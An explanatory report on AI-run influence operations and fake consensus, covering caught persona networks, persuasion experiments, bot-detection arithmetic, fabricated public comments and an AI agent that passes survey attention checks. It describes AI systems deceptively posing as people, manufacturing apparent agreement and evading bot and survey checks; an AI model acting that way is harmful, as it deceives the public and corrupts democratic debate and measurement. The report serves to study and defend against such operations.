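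Some operations that AI companies have exposed were also commercial, including the one Anthropic shut down, whose clients were all outside the United States. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a campaign on behalf of Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. A for-hire operator in Pakistan did part of the work, with instructions to post 20 times a day from each fake account and send daily progress updates. Most of the campaign's comments appeared under articles the campaign itself had generated. OpenAI thought the campaign was designed to create the appearance of engagement rather than attract real engagement.

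A contractor may have good reason to work this way, because a client can count posts and comments much more easily than changed minds and so can be satisfied with volume. The marketing firms in the net neutrality campaign did something similar when they invented the responses that the broadband industry was paying them to collect.

Sales pitches are also a poor guide to what a service delivers. A ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, asked for help with proposals to interfere in African politics. The most ambitious proposal had a budget of up to $600,000 a year and included recruiting local agents and organizing large events. OpenAI could not find any activity on the ground that matched the proposals.

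### The GoLaxy documents

The largest leak about a commercial service concerns GoLaxy, a company in Beijing. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that in April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a special adviser at Vanderbilt University, a link to a collection of PDFs in Mandarin. According to Defense One (2025), a research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010. Researchers who studied the documents said GoLaxy had worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies, though no one has publicly confirmed that the government controls it directly.

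The documents describe a system called GoPro for spreading content on social media. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that GoLaxy appears to use generative AI to mine people's social media profiles and write material that will seem authentic to them. Its campaigns targeted Hong Kong and Taiwan. Goldstein and his colleague Brett Benson argued in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that earlier operations relied on crude bots and probably had little effect, while GoLaxy was already using subtler propaganda that blends into everyday conversation.

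The leak is good evidence that a well-connected company built such a system and found customers for it, but much weaker evidence that the quiet propaganda worked. A company can exaggerate a product's success in internal documents as easily as on its website, and the people who could confirm an effect are in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes GoLaxy as part of a large Chinese market for monitoring and managing public opinion. Most of that business is domestic, but some firms have extended it to Western platforms.

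### Rating the operations

Nimmo based the Breakout Scale on evidence that outsiders can observe as soon as an operation posts, so that they can compare operations without knowing what each operator wanted.

| Category | How far the content spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | "Tech and Tariffs", a set of X accounts that seemed to amplify Chinese influence efforts |
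| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | The highest rating in an early OpenAI report |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The Burke Institute (low end) and the Rybar-linked content (top end) |
| Four | Mainstream media | The Rudnev campaign and a Russian campaign in Africa |
| Five | Celebrities, candidates and other prominent people | The pro-Trump avatars, if they are one operation |
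| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | No clear case among these |

OpenAI assigned the ratings in the first four rows. The avatars' rating follows from Nimmo's definitions. Their content appeared on several platforms, which alone would put them in Category Two, and President Trump's repost raises them to Category Five. But Trump reposted only one account, and no one has shown that the same operator ran the other 303. If that account was run separately, the others would have to be rated without the repost.

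The Yard Signs network fits Category Two at most. It stayed on X, where its replies appeared among both political users and sports fans. Since almost nobody reposted them, the content arguably never spread through either community and belongs in Category One.

A campaign can get a high rating without a large audience. The Rudnev campaign's typical Facebook posts got fewer than ten engagements, and its pages had a few hundred followers. OpenAI still put the campaign in Category Four because regional Argentinian news outlets seem to have published some of its articles. The African campaign got the same rating for articles on news sites in several countries. Many were by "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly held a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but OpenAI found no credible evidence that he exists. The Rybar-linked accounts had far more followers than either campaign but got a lower rating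 because no mainstream outlet picked up their content.

The Decoder reported that no operation in the early OpenAI report was rated above Category Two, and two later operations reached Category Four. This rise is weak evidence that AI has made operations more effective, because it is based on a handful of cases and both Category Four operations earned that rating by placing articles on news sites, which operators did long before language models.

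### The 2022 midterm networks

Similar networks that operated without AI provide a baseline for judging what AI has added. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, Twitter released data on six networks it had removed, three with technical links to China and three with links to Iran. DiResta, Cryst and colleagues analyzed the data for the Stanford Internet Observatory and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab in *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms*. Of the 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84 percent) had no likes.

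That figure probably overstates the failure a little. The total seems to include retweets, and a like on a retweet normally goes to the original post. In addition, about 44 percent of the tweets came from a single pro-China network that mostly posted about other subjects.

Some accounts did better than the average. One Iran-linked network had only 16 accounts but collected about 1.36 million likes on 24,579 tweets. Its most popular persona, "AliciaSmith987", had 24,319 followers. The network took part in "Follow Back Resistance", a custom among anti-Trump users of following anyone who follows them, and so gained an audience already keen to share such posts. A human operator achieved this with memes and slogans, without needing a language model.

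Another Iran-linked network had five accounts. One posed as a progressive organization called 10Votes and endorsed candidates. It had only 2,244 followers, but an NBC station in Washington quoted one of its tweets, and a candidate for county commissioner in Texas shared its endorsement on his Facebook page. The television report puts this network in Category Four by Nimmo's definitions, while the network with 1.36 million likes may have stayed in Category One.

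OpenAI's data on the Rybar-linked accounts nearly isolate the effect of audience size. A user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and six of them appeared on X under different accounts. The most-viewed tweet got more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed got 57 and came from an account with 827. With only six tweets, wording or timing could explain part of the gap, but OpenAI's conclusion that follower count mattered most is plausible. Language models have made tweets easier to produce but haven't done much to help operations gain followers.

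### Why the caught operations may mislead

Investigators found fox8 because its operator didn't filter out an obvious phrase, which would have taken one line of code. Yang and Menczer called the network "likely the tip of the iceberg" for this reason. A more careful operator might have escaped notice, so these cases don't show that AI-run networks are ineffective.

Even a long list of failed operations is weak evidence about operators who avoid getting caught. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 80 careless operations all fail and 20 careful ones all succeed. If investigators catch half of the careless operations but only one in 20 of the careful ones, they will find 40 failures and one success, even though a fifth of all operations succeeded.

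AI companies' reports also miss some operations, because a company sees only what people do with its own models. By October 2025 OpenAI had reported more than 40 networks, including scammers and hackers. But it could not have watched the Yard Signs operator after the operator switched to Dolphin, a model anyone can run independently. AI companies also have an interest in announcing that they stopped an operation before it did much harm, while firms like Alethea have an interest in making the threat look serious.

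Early removal also makes operations look weaker. DiResta and colleagues credited Twitter's staff with stopping the midterm networks before they gained significant reach. The low figures therefore partly measure how well Twitter enforced its rules, and the same networks might have grown on a platform that didn't remove them.

The known cases are also biased in the opposite direction, toward operations with large audiences, because those attract journalists. The Times would have had less reason to write about the avatars if nobody had watched them. Some operations are probably too small for anyone to notice.

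### Whether a large success could stay hidden

An operation that changed millions of minds would be hard to hide, which is one answer to the problem of missing cases. Real people would repeat its slogans, reporters would investigate its most popular accounts, and pollsters might notice a shift that events didn't explain. Its employees and clients would also know about it. Former staff of the Internet Research Agency talked to the press, and someone leaked GoLaxy's files.

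Records from inside an operation are especially valuable because they can reveal results that its public posts don't. OpenAI banned a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on what they called "cyber special operations". According to one report, a single province had 300 operators. According to another, the user's unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3 percent) had received more than 300 shares or comments. Officials writing to their superiors would usually want to exaggerate their results, so the low figure is fairly credible.

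The same reports also claimed success against critics of the Chinese government, who they said had lost followers, posted less or given up after sustained harassment. In one case the operators said they had provoked a dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but X had restricted his account. An operation that silences a critic can achieve its purpose without persuading anyone, and it leaves no viral post for researchers to find.

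So the lack of traces is strongest as evidence against the idea that AI networks have secretly won over a mass audience. It is much weaker evidence against small or slow operations having an effect. The service that Anthropic exposed promoted moderate opinions through long-term contact with real users, and any effect it had would look like ordinary politics. A few dozen invented neighbors might matter in a county commissioner's race, which pollsters rarely survey. Even in a national election, no poll could attribute a half-point shift to a particular set of accounts.

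The traces that influence operations leave are also useful only if somebody can examine them. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* (2026), DiResta writes that the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of influence operations between 2019 and 2024, many of them based on data that platforms supplied. The observatory then closed under political pressure, and X largely stopped sharing such data. DiResta was one of the observatory's leading researchers, so she has a stake in defending its work, but outsiders clearly have less data to work with now. In 2026, X announced that it had found some 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy, but it did not say how many people had engaged with them.

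Operations can also be discovered late. Platforms closed the Internet Research Agency's known accounts in the fall of 2017, about a year after the election it had tried to influence. If a careful operator used AI to run personas during the 2026 midterms, the evidence may not have surfaced yet.

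## Does the appearance of agreement change minds?

Apparent agreement changes what people do in some settings. Readers of a news site rated comments more generously when the comments' scores had been inflated, and a few dozen fake letters could reverse the balance of a town council's mail. But the most detailed study of a real operation, which examined the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, found no measurable effect on opinions or votes.

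Fake agreement could affect the debate in three ways. People may treat the number of speakers as evidence, people who think they are in the minority may stop speaking, and officials or journalists may react to what looks like public pressure.

### Taking numbers as evidence

Social proof is the tendency to take other people's apparent agreement as evidence or as a norm. It is often a sensible habit. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each of ten people judges such claims correctly 60 percent of the time. If all ten independently say that it is true, the odds in its favor are

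(0.6 / 0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1,

so a listener can be about 98 percent sure. If one person with the same record writes all ten comments, the listener has heard one opinion and should be only 60 percent sure. If that person would have posted the same comments whether or not the claim was true, they are worth nothing as evidence. This is why Jonas Kunst, in idw's *The next generation of disinformation* (2026), says the danger is no longer just fake news but the loss of "independent voices".

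*Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes the best-known field experiment on social proof online, which covered 101,281 comments on a news site similar to Reddit over five months. The researchers randomly raised the initial ratings of some comments, lowered those of others, and left the rest alone for comparison. *Views you can use?* (Dizikes, 2013) reports that the next person to see a comment with a raised rating was 32 percent more likely to rate it favorably. This is a relative increase, so it would turn a 5 percent chance into 6.6 percent. The advantage accumulated, and these comments ended up with average ratings 25 percent higher.

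Lowered ratings had no such lasting effect. They attracted more negative votes, but also more positive ones from readers who seemed to be correcting an unfair score. Readers followed the raised ratings under stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not under those about economics or information technology.

Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, writes that he and his co-authors found little sign that the raised ratings had attracted more generous voters. Instead, the same groups of users gave a larger share of positive votes, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion about the comment.

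Readers can approve of a comment without changing their minds about its subject. The experiment is good evidence that an operator can make a post look more popular than it otherwise would, but much weaker evidence that readers will believe the post. It also suggests that fake approval works better than fake disapproval, though an operator who wants to make a policy look unpopular can add fake approval to posts that criticize it.

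In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) measured opinions directly. They had 127 people in Britain and the United States discuss two questions, one factual and one about values, in a group chat with three AI agents. Participants gave their opinion on a scale from −50 to +50 before the chat and after each of four rounds. In one version, all three agents disagreed with the participant throughout. In another, one disagreed and two agreed. In the last, one disagreed at first, and the other two joined it in the third and fourth rounds.

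On factual questions, people changed their answers fastest and most when all three agents opposed them. Their answers changed by 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations more than when the opposition grew gradually, a medium to large difference. A lone opponent had the least effect. On questions of value, the differences were smaller and less consistent.

Lee and Lee attribute this to the structure of agreement rather than to what the agents said. But three opponents also make more opposing arguments than one, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of agreement from the effect of the arguments. The measure also counts movement in either direction, and some participants moved away from the agents. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, people often inferred that they were coordinating and held to their original view more firmly. In Orlando and colleagues' simulation, the operators'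 posts became slightly more alike when they planned together, so they might have provoked the same reaction in real readers.

### Falling silent

A fake majority could also win an argument without persuading anybody. Montgomery College's *Spiral of Silence* describes a theory in which people constantly assess what others think because they fear isolation. According to the theory, those who believe they are in the minority speak up less, and the media are less likely to cover their views. The majority then looks larger than it is, which discourages other dissenters from speaking. If fake accounts started this process, discussion among real people might keep favoring the operator's side after the accounts had disappeared.

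Ross and colleagues (2019), in *Are social bots a real threat?*, simulated a network of people who respond to the opinions around them, using rules based on studies of individual behavior. The network tended to reach a consensus, and its best-connected member determined that consensus 60 to 70 percent of the time. In a highly polarized network, bots making up 2 to 4 percent of participants could be enough to tip the climate of opinion in two out of three cases. Their success depended on their position in the network and the network's density.

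If the two sides start out equal, each should win about half the time without any bots, so winning two times out of three means the bots would change the outcome in only about one case in six. The 2 to 4 percent figure amounts to 20 to 40 bots in a forum with 1,000 active members, but 20,000 to 40,000 in a debate with a million participants.

A central position in the network may be the harder requirement to meet. The fox8 accounts had few followers and were nowhere near the center of any large network. People also learn what others think from family and colleagues, whom an operator can't easily replace. In the clearest real cases of silencing, critics of the Chinese government faced harassment and mass complaints more than a false majority.

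### Pressure on officials and journalists

An official may respond to apparent opinion without sharing it. Kreps and Kriner's email experiment comes closest to testing this because it used real legislators' offices. The offices answered AI-written letters almost as often as human ones, but a reply doesn't show how a legislator will vote. The net neutrality case suggests that fake support can be useful even to an official who has already decided, since the industry campaign's stated purpose was to give the FCC's chairman "cover". Journalists can also be fooled, as the NBC station was when it quoted the invented organization 10Votes.

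Fake messages shift the apparent balance of opinion much more when there are few real ones. Suppose a town council receives 20 messages in favor of a building project and 10 against, so 67 percent are in favor. An operator then sends 40 fake objections, which reduces apparent support to 20 out of 70, or 29 percent. The table compares this with a national debate of a million posts that starts with the same balance.

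| | Town council | National debate |
|---|---|---|
| Real messages | 30 | 1,000,000 |
| Support before the fake objections | 67% | 67% |
| Support after 40 fake objections | 29% | 67% |
| Fake objections needed for a tie | 10 | about 333,000 |
| Fake objections needed to reduce support to 29% | 40 | about 1.33 million |

In the national debate, the 40 posts lower support by less than 0.003 percentage points. At 20,000 posts a day, the network of 1,000 personas in the earlier cost estimate would need 67 days to match the effect of 40 letters on the council.

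The effect of fake messages depends on how many a decision-maker sees, and this number can be small even in a national debate. Forty hostile replies under one legislator's announcement may be most of what the legislator's staff read that day. But a town council can check its mail more easily than a national agency can, because forty unknown names are conspicuous in a small town and councilors can ask the writers where they live or invite them to a meeting. Whether the fake letters would change the council's vote also depends on how much its members care about the mail, which can't be calculated from the number of letters.

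### The Russian posts of 2016

Field evidence from national politics mostly points to small effects. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) used surveys and Twitter feeds from 1,496 Americans during the 2016 campaign to compare changes in each person's opinions with the number of Russian posts in that person's feed.

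The researchers roughly estimated that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one post by the agency in the eight months before the election. But 1 percent of the people in the study accounted for 70 percent of the exposures, and 10 percent accounted for 98 percent. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, so the posts mostly reached people who were already likely to vote for Trump. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

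Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the posts and changes in people's positions on eight issues, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. They estimated that the posts reduced Trump's vote among the people studied by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from a 1.15-point loss to a 0.78-point gain. That rules out a large swing to Trump but not a very small one. For comparison, Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points, although Clinton would have needed to win other states as well.

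The study was observational, so other differences between people with more and less exposure could have hidden an effect. It covered only Twitter, although the agency was also active on Facebook and Instagram, and it couldn't measure any reaction among politicians or journalists.

It is also a poor test of fake agreement in particular, because 1 percent of the Russian accounts produced 89 percent of the agency's posts that appeared in people's feeds. Most of the exposure therefore came from a few prominent accounts, often through retweets by ordinary users, rather than from many apparently independent people saying the same thing.

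Experiments on campaign advertising give similar results on a larger scale. *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites an analysis of 40 field experiments that put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections at zero. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with only small effects on turnout. However, advertisements usually come from an obvious partisan, whereas fake crowds are meant not to look partisan. The experiments show that votes are hard to change, but not how voters respond when a message seems to come from their neighbors.

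### AI in one-to-one conversation

The evidence that AI can change minds by arguing with people individually is much stronger. The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. In each conversation, a model argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Conversations were more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, by 41 percent for GPT-4o and 52 percent for GPT-4.5. Between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

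Personalization added only about 0.4 points on a 100-point scale, which fits the Zurich team's finding that it made almost no difference. Filling the conversation with checkable claims was the most successful strategy, but it made the models less accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to rely on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent with other strategies.

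A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with expert human persuaders, including professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a conversation about a neutral subject. The AI models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

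Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. The effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human conversations from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

AI can also persuade people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the models mostly mobilized supporters rather than converting opponents. An operator who could hold such conversations on a large scale would have less need to invent signatures.

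### Why a fake crowd is different

A fake crowd is supposed to persuade by its apparent size, so disclosing that one operator wrote all the messages would remove what was meant to make it convincing. A chatbot persuades through the content of its messages, so it can be open about being an AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect.

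Posing as an ordinary person may also take away much of AI's advantage in argument, because a persona that wrote at a model's usual length and speed would not pass for human. In the contest with the debaters, the models wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against the AI, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

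The conditions of the experiments are also hard to reproduce. Participants in the contest were paid and typically spent 14 minutes in a conversation. Someone scrolling through a feed can ignore a stranger's political argument, and all three papers note that it is hard to get people to engage outside a paid survey.

A persona network could combine the two methods by having one persona argue with a person while others express agreement. The service that Anthropic exposed had some of what this would require, including long-term exchanges with real users. These persuasion experiments tested one persuader at a time, so their effects can't simply be multiplied by the number of personas.

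### The case that the threat is exaggerated

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that fears about AI-generated misinformation are overblown because demand, rather than supply, limits how much of it people consume. False stories were already easy to make and find, yet the average internet user consumed very few of them. In their view, most of the demand comes from a small group of people who distrust institutions or are strongly partisan. AI does little to enlarge this group, and it doesn't increase how much attention people can give to what they read.

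They give a similar answer to the argument that AI will make misinformation more convincing. Most people would rarely see the improved misinformation because they get their news from a few mainstream outlets. AI can also improve reliable news, which is much more common. They calculate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance. The expensive part of personalized messaging is reaching the right people, and AI-written text doesn't make that cheaper. They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies.

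Simon and Altay returned to the subject after the 2024 elections, when the predicted disaster had not happened. They think this is partly because people generally trust their own beliefs and experience more than what others tell them. Repetition makes a claim more believable in laboratory studies, but the effect disappears when people don't trust the source. In one study, repeated false statements by Donald Trump became more credible to Republicans and less credible to Democrats.

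Scott Alexander reaches a similar conclusion on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, with a different argument. He takes seriously the possibility that someone's online friends are secretly propaganda bots, which Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside as speculative, but he expects this to happen rarely or not at all. Well-known people already have many strangers wanting to befriend and persuade them, and they cope by talking mainly to people they know or whom others vouch for. Small communities have their own jargon and standards, which outsiders find hard to copy. If these filters fail, platforms can require proof of identity or a payment for each account, and users will accept the inconvenience if the alternative is a site full of bots.

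Alexander also thinks fear of exposure will deter many bot operators. If he learned that a friend he had talked to every day for a year was a Pepsi chatbot, he would never buy another Pepsi. He expects most bots to promote cryptocurrency scams, since people rarely change their minds about big political questions. Where bots do spread propaganda, he expects established institutions to have more of them than dissidents do, so the larger danger may be that these bots drown out dissent.

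Some of Alexander's argument has held up well. The fox8 network did promote cryptocurrency, TikTok concluded that the pro-Trump avatars belonged to spammers, and PromptPasta mostly praised people already in power. Other parts look weaker. Alexander expected human propagandists to write much better than chatbots for many years, and members of r/ChangeMyView, a community with its own rules and customs, did not publicly identify the Zurich accounts. The threat of a backlash also deters propagandists only if people can find out who runs a persona. Alexander predicted that fewer than 10 percent of his readers in 2030 will say they have had a good friend for more than a month who turned out to be a chatbot, or whom they strongly suspect of being one. A survey testing that prediction would miss any chatbots that readers never suspected.

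### The swarm researchers' reply

Schroeder and colleagues accept in their *Science* article that the Russian result showed no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that the agency depended on human workers, who were expensive, slow and limited in how many variations they could test, and that AI could remove those limits. They add that the agency also wanted to create doubt and distrust, so a study of votes doesn't fully measure its success.

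They also answer the argument about supply and demand. As the Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* summarizes it, the central risk is "not only false content" but synthetic consensus. Someone who never looks for misinformation may still notice what most people in a hobby forum seem to think. A fake consensus can also consist entirely of opinions, with no false claims.

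This is a fair objection to Simon, Altay and Mercier, whose evidence is mainly about who reads false stories. It is a weaker objection to the study of Russian posts, because cheaper writing alone would not have changed who saw those posts or the fact that news media and politicians filled far more of people's feeds. To reach more people, operators would need AI to help them enter communities and gain followers there, and the AI-run text networks caught so far have mostly failed to do that.

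The *Science* article also states that citizens update their opinions based on peer norms "more so than evidence", but it cites no study for the claim. The experiments with AI persuaders suggest that information matters a great deal, at least in conversation. The important question for swarms is whether several apparent speakers persuade people better than one speaker who makes the same case equally often. Usman and Williamson's simulation tested almost exactly this and found no reliable advantage for several speakers, but its public consisted of language models.

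## How can public opinion about AI be measured when it can be faked?

The most reliable way to measure public opinion about AI is to pick people at random and ask them. Social media, official comment dockets and many online surveys count anyone who takes part, so an operator can add invented people to all three. Random samples have other weaknesses, but invented people are much harder to add to them. In 2026 the better surveys showed that most Americans opposed new data centers in their area and wanted the government to do more to regulate AI. The share who worry about human extinction ranges from about a quarter to three-quarters, depending on the question.

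### Social media posts

A count of posts gives the most weight to the people who post most. If ten members of a forum post 50 times each and another 490 post once, the ten have written more than half of the posts. People who only read aren't counted. So post counts would be a poor guide to public opinion even if every account were real, and a persona network can cheaply add thousands of posts.

Some detection programs evaluate one account at a time. They are trained on accounts that people have labeled as real or fake, and learn which features separate the two groups, such as an account's age, its posting rate and its ratio of followers to accounts followed. The program then scores each new account, and the researcher chooses the threshold above which an account counts as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also mislabels more real people. These programs do badly on fakes that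 don't resemble the labeled examples, which may be why Botometer missed nearly all of the fox8 network.

Researchers also look for coordination between accounts. They record which links, hashtags and images each account shared and when, and measure how similar each pair of accounts is. They then look for clusters among the pairs that are more similar than unconnected users would normally be. A language model can vary the wording of the posts, but the fake accounts still have to promote the same thing.

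Unrelated accounts can match by coincidence. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so a coincidence that affects one pair in a billion would produce 500 false matches. Fans of the same singer also share the same links at the same time. Researchers therefore have to examine clusters of matching accounts by hand, usually without the connection records that platforms can check.

### Why most flagged accounts can be real

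Suppose 2 percent of a million accounts are fake, and a detector catches 90 percent of the fakes but wrongly flags 5 percent of the real accounts.

| | Fake | Real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 18,000 | 49,000 | 67,000 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 931,000 | 933,000 |

Only 18,000 of the 67,000 flagged accounts, or 27 percent, are fake. Real accounts outnumber fakes by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them can produce more false flags than correct ones. For 90 percent of the flagged accounts to be fake, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.2 percent of real ones.

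A second test helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If it had the same error rates and checked only the flagged accounts, it would flag 16,200 fakes and 2,450 real accounts, so 87 percent of the accounts flagged by both tests would be fake. In practice, two tests often make the same mistakes. For example, both may flag a retired person who posts all day about one subject.

The same arithmetic is one reason that published estimates of "percent bots" disagree. A researcher who simply reported the share of flagged accounts in this example would say that 6.7 percent were fake, more than three times the true figure. If the error rates are known, there is a correction:

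true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate) = (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 2%

But the answer is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. Assuming a rate of 4 percent gives an answer of 3.1 percent, while assuming 6 percent gives 0.8 percent. Error rates measured on one set of accounts often don't hold for another, as Yang and Menczer found when they ran OpenAI's text detector on randomly chosen accounts.

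Estimates also differ because people count different things. Some bots deceive nobody, such as a weather service that posts automatically, and some fake accounts are run by people, such as the Internet Research Agency employees who posed as Americans. Twitter used to tell investors that false or spam accounts were fewer than 5 percent of the daily users it could show advertisements to. In 2017 Onur Varol and colleagues estimated that 9 to 15 percent of active accounts were bots. Both estimates could have been right, because they used different definitions and covered different groups of accounts. Counting posts instead of accounts also changes the figure. If the 20,000 fakes in the example post 20 times a day and real users post once, the fakes are 2 percent of the accounts but write 29 percent of the posts.

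### X's location labels

In November 2025, X began showing the country or region where it thinks each account is based. This label is a useful check because it doesn't depend on what the account's operator writes. If a profile describes a nurse in Ohio but the label shows a country in South Asia, readers have good reason to doubt the profile.

The labels are much less useful for estimating how much opinion is fake. An operator can use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country, and X warns that VPNs can make the label wrong. Real Americans also travel, live abroad and use VPNs for privacy, so the base-rate problem applies here too. Users can choose to show a broad region instead of a country. An operator inside the United States would not need to disguise their location, and the person behind the Yard Signs network may have been American.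 A foreign label also does not identify a motive, because a government employee, a spammer and a sincere foreigner with opinions about American politics could all have the same label.

### Official comments

Comment dockets attract people with strong opinions and people an organization has asked to write. Agencies are supposed to weigh the arguments rather than count the comments, but officials and journalists often treat the totals as a measure of support. The people who submitted fake net neutrality comments in 2017 exploited that habit.

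A recent case concerns the South Coast Air Quality Management District in Southern California, which was considering rules to reduce pollution from gas heating in buildings. CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026) summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation, which found that an AI-powered advocacy platform called CiviClick had been the source of more than 20,000 comments against the rules. Most items on the district's agenda get fewer than ten comments, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*

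The district's staff became suspicious after reviewing the comments' language and metadata. Planning Magazine reports that they contacted about 175 of the people whose names were on the emails. Five replied, and three said they had not sent a comment.

At least three comments carried the names of people who deny sending them, but the five replies don't show that 60 percent of all the comments, or 12,000, were falsely signed. Even if the five people who replied were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 95 percent. They probably weren't, because people who discover that someone has used their name have more reason to reply. A district spokeswoman told Government Technology that there were too few replies to draw a definitive conclusion.

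The district also didn't conclude that AI had written the comments, and that matters less than whether the people named on them had agreed to them. If a resident who opposes the rules has a program draft a letter, then approves and sends it, the letter represents a real opinion. Someone could also write a letter by hand and sign a stranger's name to it. Software that recognizes AI-written text can't establish whether the supposed signer consented, but asking that person can.

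An agency could properly check whether comments are genuine by choosing a few hundred at random and trying repeatedly to reach each signer by phone and mail. If 300 randomly chosen signers all confirmed their comments, the agency could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the total were false. The district is considering requiring commenters to verify that they are human. This would stop a program from submitting comments by itself, but a person could still submit them under other people's names.

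The board did not adopt the rules. The Los Angeles Times reported that the flood of comments "almost certainly" influenced the decision, and the district's spokeswoman said she couldn't comment on whether it had. Environmental groups have asked the state attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. These groups supported the rules, so they have an interest in discrediting the opposition, but the three denials came from the district's own inquiry. CiviClick faces similar allegations over gas projects in North Carolina.

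### Opt-in online surveys

Many online surveys draw on panels of people who signed up to answer questions for money. The pollster chooses participants who together resemble the population, then weights the answers, so that if the sample has too few young men, each young man's answers count for more. These steps can correct for an unbalanced panel of real people, but not for an AI agent that claims to be a young man, and the weighting may even make the agent's answers count for more.

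In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested an AI agent built to take surveys. The agent adopted a persona with a given age, education and politics, remembered its earlier answers and matched its writing to the persona's education. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials of attention checks, the trick questions that pollsters use to catch careless participants and simple bots. Westwood estimated that the agent cost about five cents per survey, while a human participant might earn $1.50. He also calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have changed which candidate was ahead in each of seven national polls before the 2024 election.

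A few fake responses can reverse a poll only when the result is close. In a poll of 1,600 people, a candidate with a one-point lead has 16 more supporters than the opponent, so 17 fake responses for the opponent would reverse the order. They would change the result by only about a point, which is less than the poll's ordinary sampling error. But if 61 percent of 1,320 people oppose something and 14 percent support it, an operator would need about 620 fake supporters to close the gap.

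Pollsters and survey researchers disagree about how seriously AI agents threaten online surveys. Verasight's *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025) accepted that the agents are hard to detect and that their answers differ from people's, but argued that solutions exist. Verasight is a polling company, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

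*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) is more critical. It distinguishes a person who uses a chatbot to help with answers, an agent that completes a survey after a person gives it the link, and an agent that joins a panel and takes surveys there without human help. It argues that Westwood demonstrated only the second. To stay on a panel, an agent would need an account with a believable history and would have to pass checks on its device and its behavior across many surveys. The reply also objects that Westwood withheld his code, so nobody can reproduce the results. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's study, rejected the reply. One of its five writers works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, and another used to advise the company.

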